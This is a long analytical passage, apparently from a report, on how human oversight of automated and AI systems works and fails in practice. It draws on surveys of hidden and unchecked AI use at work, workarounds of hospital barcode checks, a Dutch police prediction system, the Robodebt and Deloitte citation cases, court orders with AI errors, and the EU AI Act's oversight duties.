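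*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI involved. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. They were least willing to give it autonomy in design, work with people, and tasks central to their identity as developers. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act on their behalf.

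However, developers were more willing to let AI make the decisions when a task was more demanding. On Choudhuri and colleagues' scale, this means that the developer can still veto a decision but no longer has to approve it. This is worrying if the most demanding tasks are also those where mistakes are hardest to spot.

These answers are a poor guide to what developers actually do. Someone who writes that AI must never change code without approval might still approve every change unread when busy. One of the two main questions asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and the researchers used rules to infer each person's limit from what they wrote. The 448 developers are also fewer than 6% of the 8,000 invited.

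### Choosing what the system receives

The clearest examples of staff feeding a system chosen inputs come from hospital barcode scanning, which involves no AI. Before giving a medicine, a nurse is supposed to scan the package and the patient's wristband so the system can check that the patient, medicine, dose, route and time are correct. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. For example, staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts, or scanned several patients' medicines in advance and then carried them on a cart.

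The system still receives valid scans, but they no longer show that the medicine is next to the right patient. If a nurse scans medicines for two patients at the cart and then mixes up the cups at the bedside, the record shows two correct administrations. The nursing-home staff in Alter's theory did something similar when they split a blocked dose into several smaller ones. In both cases, the software worked as designed on inputs that staff had arranged to pass its checks.

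Nurses often bypassed barcode scanning for reasons other than carelessness. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, lists missing or unusable barcodes on drugs and wristbands, unavailable devices, network problems, inflexible software and distractions. A patient who needs a painkiller shouldn't have to wait for a new wristband, so a workaround can be the right decision at the time. But if the nurse scans a copy of the barcode, whoever could replace the wristband doesn't find out that it's unreadable, and the next nurse has the same problem. A button marked "wristband unreadable" would let the nurse give the medicine and report the fault, as long as using it took no longer than scanning the copy.

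Workers can also change the data an AI system learns from without intending to. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, describes Dutch patrol officers who sometimes avoided work on the street or departed from protocol because they anticipated the data entry it would create. Incidents that officers never record cannot enter the data used to predict crime. The effect on the police's prediction system was probably limited, because the system concentrated on crimes that the public often reports, such as burglary and car theft.

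### An interpreter between the tool and its users

*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is about that prediction system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). Waardenburg observed staff at a police station in a large Dutch city for 565 hours over 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. CAS predicted where and when crimes were most likely in the coming week. Police managers, who decided where to send patrols, never really looked at its maps. They left that to intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched databases for the police.

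At first, the intelligence officers only copied the predictions. Each week they selected 42 time slots for each of four types of crime, 168 in all, and typed every prediction into a document. Managers found the lists too long and ignored them. Both the managers and the data scientists who had built CAS told the officers to add context.

The officers wanted to know why CAS had marked an area. One explained that if the reason was a run of past crimes, patrols might help, but if it was the wealth of the neighbourhood, it would be better to warn residents to improve their locks. The officers said even the top three reasons for each prediction would be useful. The data scientists replied that the algorithm did not easily display them, and gave the officers a list of all the variables instead.

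This is surprising, because CAS used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. In its standard form, with 47 variables, the model is

log-odds of a crime = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

where each *x* is a fact about the area and each *b* is the weight that the model has learned for it. If recent burglaries add 1.2 to an area's log-odds compared with an average area, and house prices add 0.3, then recent burglaries are the larger reason for the prediction. A computer could rank all 47 contributions almost instantly. The ranking would not reveal the causes of crime, and it can mislead when variables rise and fall together, as the numbers of homes and residents do. But it would have answered much of what the officers were asking. Waardenburg and colleagues treat the gap between the algorithm's knowledge and the officers' as impossible to cross. At this station,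 much of it may have come from how the developers and users worked together.

The officers also found an apparent fault in CAS, which often predicted that burglaries would happen in the morning. When residents come home to a break-in, the police report gives a period, such as 08:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that CAS counted only the start of that period. Spreading the burglary evenly over the ten hours would put 40% of it in the slot from 08:00 to 12:00. Counting only the start puts all of it there, so patrols might arrive hours too early. The officers suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists answered that theirs was the only scientifically proven method. Another officer reported predictions of car burglaries in areas where cars were not allowed, but a data scientist insisted that there was a parking area.

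After these exchanges, the officers dealt with the problems themselves. They asked police officers what they needed, then cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots to 5 and from about 56 locations to 2. They also added details such as poor locks or possible suspects. Managers liked the shorter advice and invited the officers to their regular meetings. Burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award. Managers largely credited the algorithm, although most of its predictions no longer reached them. Burglary may also have been falling for other reasons.

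Eventually the intelligence officers hardly used CAS. They had the local IT desk build a tool in Excel that sorted past police reports and averaged the reported time periods, which they could check themselves. The managers did not know about this. At meetings they looked at their phones during the explanations and then mostly followed the advice, and the head of intelligence told staff not to bother them with which tools it came from.

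A tool can become more useful when someone who knows the streets removes its absurd predictions. But at this station, the managers believed they were following an algorithm, and the data scientists believed the officers were making its predictions meaningful. Anyone who evaluated CAS by the station's results would have been evaluating a spreadsheet and the judgment of a few colleagues instead.

Nobody tested that judgment either. The intelligence officers deleted burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. This probably removed some false alarms, but it also removed the predictions most likely to tell the police something new. The officers also added suspects' names because managers wanted them. This is more troubling, because the police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. Managers could see neither choice in the one-slide recommendations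 they received. Waardenburg recommends clear limits and close monitoring for people in this role. A simpler measure would be to state on each slide whether the advice came from CAS, the spreadsheet or the officer's own judgment.

### Counting workarounds

Waardenburg learned about the substitution by sitting beside the officers, doing some of their work and earning their trust. Such fieldwork takes years, so an ethnographer can usually cover only one or a few workplaces. Waardenburg also attended regional and national meetings where intelligence officers from other stations spoke of the need to replace the predictions. This suggests that the practice was not unique to one station, but it doesn't show how many stations had adopted it.

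Observers can count workarounds if the official procedure consists of visible steps. Researchers watched nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016 for *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, without revealing what they were studying. They recorded whether nurses used a workaround each time they gave a medicine, and looked for risk factors. Such a count can show how common workarounds are on the observed wards, but not how much harm they cause, because nurses may skip scans most often when a ward is short of staff, and short staffing could also lead to more medication errors.

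Ignored AI results are harder to count than skipped steps. An observer can see whether a nurse scans a wristband, but a radiologist who glances for two seconds at a mark the AI has put on a scan may have ignored it or recognised a harmless scar. To tell good dismissals from careless ones, researchers would need to ask the radiologist about individual marks soon afterwards and find out later which patients had cancer.

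## Surveys of workers

Unlike fieldwork, surveys can reach thousands of workplaces. But they record only what workers notice about themselves and are willing to admit, and the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### How many employees use AI

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work every day, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup sells workplace consulting, including advice on adopting AI, but its figures are more reliable than most because it recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the US population. Its samples are also large, with 23,717 employees in an earlier round in February, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026). Also in February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults a narrower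 question and found that 38% of those with jobs used chatbots for tasks at work.

Many of the other surveys report percentages of AI users only, so readers need these totals to work out the share of all employees. If 40% of AI users admit to a practice, that is about 21% of all US employees, since 53% of them use AI.

### Relying on unchecked output

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey to ask about checking AI output. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). The university and KPMG, a professional services firm that advises companies on AI, paid for the study. The researchers say they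 worked independently.

The survey question was "At your work, how often have you…", followed by a list of behaviours. Of the employees who use AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who answered "rarely". The 42% who said they did it sometimes or more often make up about 31% of all employees, since 27% never use AI at work.

Respondents also reported how often they do various kinds of checking, such as verifying that an output is accurate. On average, about half said they do so most of the time or always, and no more than 7% said they never do. It would therefore be accurate to report either that two thirds of these respondents have relied on unchecked output or that over 90% check it at least occasionally.

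Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), but also more likely to say they regularly engage critically with AI (53% compared with 40%). Training may help people recognise their own lapses, or trained people may use AI for a wider range of work. Either way, the share of workers who admit to a behaviour is a poor measure of how often it happens.

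A year later, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from a different group in *The Work AI Index 2026*, published by Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Of these, 39% said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work that they don't fully check, and 41% said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain if asked. Only 12% said they deliver AI output that they believe is wrong.

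The report's headline figure is much higher, at 69% of AI users. Hinds and colleagues describe this as the share who deliver AI work they haven't verified, don't understand or couldn't defend. But the behaviours they list include using an unapproved tool and blaming AI for one's own mistake, so the figure would apparently include a recruiter who drafts a letter with an unapproved chatbot and then checks every word.

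### Confidence in the AI

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied when people think critically about AI output, rather than how many do. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, which sells AI assistants. They recruited 319 knowledge workers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All of them used AI tools at least weekly, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

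The participants described 936 work tasks they had used AI for, about three each. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically, and whether six kinds of thinking, such as analysis and evaluation, had taken more or less effort than without AI. They also rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

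Akgun and Toker (2026) explain in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that people who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report critical thinking. People who were more confident in themselves, or in their ability to evaluate the output, were more likely to report it. General trust in AI made no significant difference, so the effect seems to depend on how capable people think the AI is at the specific task.

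This could mean that confidence makes people careless, but it could also mean that they calibrate their trust well. Someone who asks an AI to fix the grammar in an email has good reason to be confident and little reason to check, while someone asking about an unfamiliar tax rule should be less confident and check more. The effort account would predict the same pattern. To distinguish carelessness from good calibration, researchers would need to know how reliable the AI was on each task, which participants could not tell them.

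Lee and colleagues point out that thinking less critically is not the same as over-reliance, since a person may accept an answer that is correct but mediocre. They also showed participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying code. This helped people recognise it in their own work but may have led them to report more of it.

The participants' reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure and a belief that it wasn't part of their job. Some also struggled to improve the AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects. Giving them more time would help with the time pressure but not with the lack of subject knowledge.

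Gillespie and colleagues similarly found, in a much larger sample, that employees who trusted AI more at work reported less critical engagement with it, after adjustment for other factors. Employees who knew more about AI reported more critical engagement, and this association was stronger.

Participants in Lee and colleagues' study generally felt that AI reduced the effort of thinking critically. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, presents more recent Gallup data in which most of the frequent AI users reported no change in mental effort, though they spent less time searching and writing. These results may be compatible, because AI can make a few tasks easier without making the whole job less tiring.

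### Hidden use

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 57% of AI users had used AI in what Gillespie and colleagues call non-transparent ways. The figure combines questions on whether people had ever avoided revealing their use of AI tools and whether they had presented AI-generated content as their own. Some of these people were deceiving their employers, but others may just have sent an email without mentioning that AI drafted it.

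Hinds and colleagues asked workers whether they hide AI use from their organisation, wording that suggests more deliberate concealment, and 32% said they do. A third downplay how much AI helps them, and another third exaggerate their AI skills. Some workers evidently worry about seeming dependent on AI, and others about seeming bad at using it.

### Why estimates of unapproved use differ

Estimates of the share of workers who use unapproved AI range from about two fifths to about three quarters. Hinds and colleagues' figure is at the low end. The other estimates come from news reports of surveys for companies. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) covers one for Ricoh, which sells office equipment and workplace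 technology. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covers two more, for the identity software company Okta and the careers website Resume Now.

| Sponsor | Reported | Respondents | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | 2026 | Full-time computer-based workers | Use tools the employer hasn't approved | 38% |
| Ricoh | October 2026 | Workers | Use unapproved tools every month | About 50% |
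| Okta | June 2026 | Workers | Use tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
| PagerDuty | June 2026 | Office workers | Secretly use banned tools | About 67% |
| Resume Now | June 2026 | 1,020 employees | Have used AI tools they found themselves | 76% |

The same worker could count as a user of unapproved AI in some of these surveys and not in others, because their definitions differ. Suppose a recruiter at a company with no AI policy used a personal ChatGPT account once, last spring, to shorten a job advertisement. The employer hasn't approved the tool and didn't help the recruiter find it, but nobody has banned it, and the recruiter doesn't use it every month.

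The share of workers who report using unapproved tools depends heavily on the period the question covers. If every worker had a 10% chance of using one in any given month, independently of other months, 72% would use one at least once in a year (1 − 0.9^12). In practice the same people probably use these tools month after month, so the gap between the monthly and yearly figures would be smaller.

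These definitions can't explain the order of the figures, though. Every banned tool is also unapproved, and everyone who uses unapproved tools monthly has used one at some point. In the same group of people, PagerDuty's and Ricoh's figures should be lower than Glean's, but both are higher. The differences must come from who took part, how the researchers worded the question, or how headlines summarised the results.

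The two highest figures also can't apply to all US employees, because only 53% told Gallup that they use AI at work even a few times a year. If Glean's 38% held for those AI users, about 20% of all employees would be using unapproved tools. But Glean's respondents use AI more than most people. The rate among its lightest users was 24%, which would give about 13% of all employees. So roughly 13% to 20% seems a better guess for all US employees than a half or two thirds, unless many people conceal their use.

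The sponsors have an interest in how these surveys turn out. Okta sells tools for controlling access to company systems, and Glean sells a platform that gives AI access to company information. This may influence which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, even if their figures are accurate. The PagerDuty and Ricoh figures deserve the least weight until readers can check them against the full questionnaires.

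### Competing explanations

Poor official tools are one explanation for unapproved use. Hinds and colleagues found that 53% of workers who could not get the information they needed through their AI systems used unapproved tools, compared with 21% of those who could. They also describe a university that pays for Google's and OpenAI's tools but not for Claude, where academics with research budgets buy Claude themselves and their colleagues go without. This explanation fits the theory of workarounds, but it is also the one that best suits Glean's business. Workers who are generally unhappy with their employer might both criticise its tools and ignore its rules, so better tools might reduce unapproved use by less than these figures suggest.

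These surveys offer little direct evidence that slow approval leads workers to find AI tools elsewhere, though it is plausible. Hinds and colleagues say that high performers often work around official systems that are too slow, too narrow or too disconnected from their work, but this combines several complaints. They also attribute government workers' low use of AI (63%, against 87% for the whole sample) partly to slow procurement and security checks. Slow approval may therefore lead some people to do without AI rather than find it elsewhere. A better test would compare companies that approve a tool in a week with similar companies that take six months.

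Many employees face unclear rules. Only 26% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI, and 56% of AI users in the Melbourne and KPMG survey had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. But clearer rules were not associated with better compliance. Reports of breaches such as uploading company information to public AI tools were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy on its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%).

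Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective, but the percentages don't show this if they cover only people who use AI. Suppose 30 of 100 employees still use AI under a ban and 67% of them upload company information, which makes 20 people. At a company without a policy, 80 of 100 might use AI and 33% of them upload information, which makes 26. Fewer employees would upload information under the ban, even though the percentage is twice as high. Bans do seem to deter some people, since 14% of employees who never use AI at work said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed.

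Fear of being judged explains why workers hide their AI use better than it explains why they use unapproved tools, because they can hide their use of approved tools too. The fear is reasonable, given the experiments in which managers trusted AI users less. In Glean's survey, 64% of workers at companies that had cited AI as a reason for layoffs hid their AI use, compared with 18% at companies that had had no layoffs. But workers may also have other reasons to hide it, such as avoiding the extra work they would get if they finished early.

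That gap may also arise partly because some people say yes to whatever a survey asks. In companies that had cited AI in layoffs, about 70% of workers reported each of three behaviours: using unapproved tools, delivering work they couldn't explain and exaggerating their AI skills. Where there had been no layoffs, all three rates were 27% or lower. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 100 say yes to everything. Among the other 900, 10% report AI-related layoffs and 30% report using unapproved tools, with no connection between the two. In total, 190 people report such layoffs, and 127 of them (67%) report using unapproved tools, compared with 30% of everyone else. Hinds and colleagues removed inattentive respondents, which should have reduced this problem, but their adjustments for industry and amount of AI use would not remove the rest.

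### What workers can't or won't report

In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% of AI users said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, but workers can't report mistakes they don't know about. Suppose two recruiters each receive 100 AI-drafted letters, 10 of which are wrong. One checks every letter and catches 8 of the errors. The other checks 20 letters and finds 2. If a researcher asks how many errors the AI made, the first recruiter will report four times as many as the second, despite having sent out only 2 wrong letters rather than 8.

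Glean's results have the same ambiguity. Among workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 79% had caught and fixed an AI error in the past month, compared with 64% of those who reported the least benefit. Hinds and colleagues attribute this to better checking, but these workers might also have received more wrong outputs. Surveys of this kind can't measure over-reliance without data on how many outputs were wrong.

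People who hide their AI use from their employer may also hide it from a survey. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still warn that employees may have under-reported careless and inappropriate use. If a quarter of the people who hide their AI use denied it to Glean, the true share would be 43% instead of 32%. Denial may be most common where workers most fear punishment, which would make strict employers look more successful than they are.

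Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each worker to toss a coin in private before answering whether they hide their AI use. Workers say yes if the coin lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of workers hide their AI use. Nobody can tell whether a particular worker's yes came from the coin, which makes honesty safer. But the method can't uncover errors that workers never noticed.

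## Failure reports and legal duties of oversight

Unlike a survey, a failure report starts from a particular error that somebody noticed. In a good one, the reader can follow a single output from whoever produced it, past the people responsible for checking it, to the person who objected. In many of these reports, organisations are explaining their own mistakes, so the reports are more reliable on dates and documents than on motives.

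### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that claimed back welfare payments from people who had supposedly been overpaid. It used simple automation rather than AI, but it is unusually well documented because a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel witnesses) traced who knew about its faults and when. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

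The main fault was a method called income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but tax records often showed only a total for the year, so the software assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these figures are invented). Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Spread over the whole year, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software calculates an entitlement of

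550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 a fortnight

and a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850. This person owes nothing.

An official who rechecked Robodebt's arithmetic would have found no mistake. The person accused had to do most of the checking, using payslips that could be several years old, since the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Payslips could correct only that person's debt, and the method itself could be corrected only by someone with power over the whole scheme.

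*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, had reservations about the lack of testing while the department was designing Robodebt in 2014. The Department of Social Services separately asked for legal advice, and learned that November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the commission found no evidence of anyone passing this advice to Human Services at the time, so the department designing the scheme had apparently not seen it.

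The warnings continued after the scheme began. Public servants told the commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members hearing individual appeals rejected income averaging in many cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision could cancel one person's debt, but the software kept producing others.

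The Robodebt commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers looking for savings (preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, 2023). A better channel for raising concerns might not have been enough, because escalation works only if the person who receives the warning wants to know or has to act on it regardless. In its response, the Australian Government wrote that existing checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

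### Deloitte's invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. The department agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse computer code, after seeing a proposal that set out the risks. Deloitte (2025) later told the Department of Finance that its staff had also used generative AI for two small jobs just before delivering the report: shortening a summary of the court case that had ended Robodebt, and completing and formatting the citations.

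The finished report cited a book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, on five pages. No such book exists, though Crawford has written blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI outputs against the original sources, and wrote that a review had corrected some errors but missed others. A reviewer reading the citation would see an author who works in the field, a plausible title and a real publisher, and would have to look up the book to discover the problem. The department received the report in July 2025 and does not seem to have noticed the problem either.

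Seven weeks later, a welfare academic's concerns reached both organisations through a journalist. Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, phoned Deloitte that afternoon and demanded an answer by the end of the day (Rishniw, 2025). These concerns drew a response much faster than the warnings about Robodebt did, perhaps because a newspaper was about to publish them and because correcting footnotes costs far less than giving up a savings measure.

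The two sides then disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte said it had told the department the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The earlier approval may have made the other uses harder to spot, because the department had reason to think it already knew where Deloitte was using AI.

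Deloitte's accounts of the review are also hard to reconcile. In September it described a review that had missed some errors, but in October its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The failure was over-reliance if the reviewers read the footnotes and believed them, but it was routing around if they skipped a required check, in which case teaching them to recognise AI errors wouldn't solve the problem. Deloitte corrected the report, stood by its findings and refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

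### Court orders that skipped review

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders containing AI-made errors. Both gave an account of what had happened in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. The table draws on the letters from Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025):

| | Judge Neals, New Jersey | Judge Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
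| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for drafting from public case documents |
| Order published | 30 June | 20 July |
| Who raised the errors | Defence lawyers | The defendants |
| Order withdrawn or replaced | 23 July | 23 July |
| New safeguards | A written ban on AI, more review | A check by a second clerk, printed copies of cited cases |

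The errors in the two judges' orders were serious. Grassley (2025) recounts that defence lawyers in Neals's case found two quotations that the order had wrongly attributed to their clients. The order also quoted words that did not appear in the court decisions it cited, and wrongly stated that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had dismissed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the two judges' orders misquoted state law and referred to people unconnected to the case.

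Both judges wrote that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that this time an early draft had reached the public record without that review. The reviewers apparently never saw the drafts, so these cases don't show reviewers trusting AI too much. Neither judge explained who released his or her draft or how an unreviewed document could become a court order.

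Neals had already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. The intern used it anyway and didn't disclose it. Even when a draft is reviewed, concealment could weaken the review, because a reviewer who thinks a law student wrote the draft may check the reasoning but not whether the quotations exist.

Wingate's rule about printing cases is a sensible way to make checking easier. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a reader with the printed case can check a quotation in a minute or two. But the rule helps only with drafts that go through review, and neither judge described a control that would stop an unreviewed draft at publication.

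Other courts can't learn from an AI failure if the judge describes it as a clerical mistake. The public might never have learned about the role of AI in Wingate's order. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports that he first called the errors "clerical", declined to explain them and refused a request from the state attorney general's office to restore the original order to the public record. He acknowledged the AI use only after Grassley's letter.

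### The cases without a failure report

Reports like these can't show how often the same process worked. Two withdrawals would mean a failure rate of 2% if judges' staff had used AI on 100 orders that year, but 0.02% if they had used it on 10,000. Nobody seems to know which rate is closer to the truth. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of judges taking action over possible AI use in court filings, and did not systematically track such cases nationally.

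The number of failures is uncertain too. Defence lawyers have good reason to check every quotation in an order against their clients, and Deloitte's report happened to reach an academic who knew the subject. The same errors in a report that no expert reads might never be noticed. It is also unusually easy to prove that a cited book does not exist. The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title, to support a point about software design that had little to do with the article's argument. Someone who checked only that the article existed would have corrected the title and left the misuse in place.

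Without data on the successes, it is also hard to tell what caused the failures. Both judges blamed a skipped review. If staff skip review on 1% of all orders, the chance that two unrelated failures would both fall in that 1% is one in 10,000, so skipping review looks like an important cause. If staff skip it on 60% of orders, both failures would involve a skipped review by chance 36% of the time. An investigator could estimate how often staff skip review by examining a random sample of orders that nobody complained about.

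### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act tries to settle who is responsible for oversight before anything goes wrong. Its strictest rules for AI systems in use cover those it classifies as high-risk, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people with that job must be able to:

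- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the law names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

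Employers and other organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using such a system at work. The Robodebt warnings did not trigger a duty to suspend, which would have required the organisation to act on the concerns as well as hear them.

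These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. There is also an exemption for older systems. For example, a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can generally keep selling the same model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

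The same amendment weakened a broader duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 does not specify what share of errors the overseer must catch, and its wording on automation bias is especially difficult to enforce. An employer could formally satisfy it with a slide warning staff not to trust the system too much, which would not help a recruiter who has 30 seconds to do five minutes' work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

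Regulators haven't settled how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. Deloitte might have passed a checklist, since it had training, a policy and a review step. In a more demanding experiment, an auditor could plant false citations in draft reports and count how many the reviewers catch. To be about 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 90% of them, the auditor would need to plant 29 and see every one caught, because reviewers who catch only 90% would have a 0.9^29 ≈ 5% chance of catching all 29. A large company could afford this test, but it measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error the auditor thought to plant.

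### Disputes about the person in the loop

Some critics doubt that oversight rules protect people at all. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. He concludes that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer reassures the public while the faults remain. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the frontline worker who was supposed to catch it.

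The evidence for the first step is mixed. The results for the testers who approved planted dangerous commands and for most of the bail judges support it, but those for the hotline staff in Allegheny County and the child protection teams in Colorado count against it. People can oversee some systems under some conditions, so the safer conclusion is that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it. Under a similar proposal from Green, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review its case before the agency could go ahead.

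The second step holds even if reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an agency would reject an algorithm that wrongly refuses benefits to 5% of applicants, but accepts it because a reviewer is expected to catch most of the errors. If the reviewer catches only a fifth of them, 4% of applicants still lose benefits wrongly. None of them would have if the agency had kept an accurate older process. The oversight rule has then caused harm, even though the reviewer prevented some wrongful refusals.

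Defenders of human oversight can reply that, besides catching errors in advance, it gives affected people a named reviewer to appeal to, who can hear facts that the system never had. The person in the Robodebt example could show a reviewer payslips proving that they had earned nothing while on benefits. Reviewing appeals is also easier than monitoring every decision. If 2% of all decisions but 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer sees errors often enough to stay alert, and each appeal comes from someone with a strong motive to explain what went wrong.

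Green is sceptical of relying on a right to human review, and Robodebt shows one reason to be. People can use this right only if they know that a decision is wrong and have the time and confidence to challenge it. If 5% of 400,000 people appealed and every appeal succeeded, 380,000 would still have false debts. A right to appeal protects people who don't appeal only if somebody counts the successful appeals and has the power, or preferably the duty, to suspend the system when there are too many.

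The person in the loop may also need protection. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a human operator who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of the paper's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. They made serious mistakes, but focusing on these draws attention away from the decision to build a system that hands over control at the most difficult moment.

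The court cases fit this idea only partly. The intern chose to use ChatGPT against instructions and bears some responsibility. But a law school intern does not normally decide when a federal court publishes an opinion, so blaming the intern would not explain the more important failure. Both judges wrote that they had taken action over the staff member's conduct, and both changed their procedures.

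A clearer example is a recruiter who has more AI-drafted letters than they can check in a working day. The employer can name the recruiter as the human overseer, train them, give them authority to reject any letter, and still discipline them when a wrong one goes out. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although a court might decide that support includes it.
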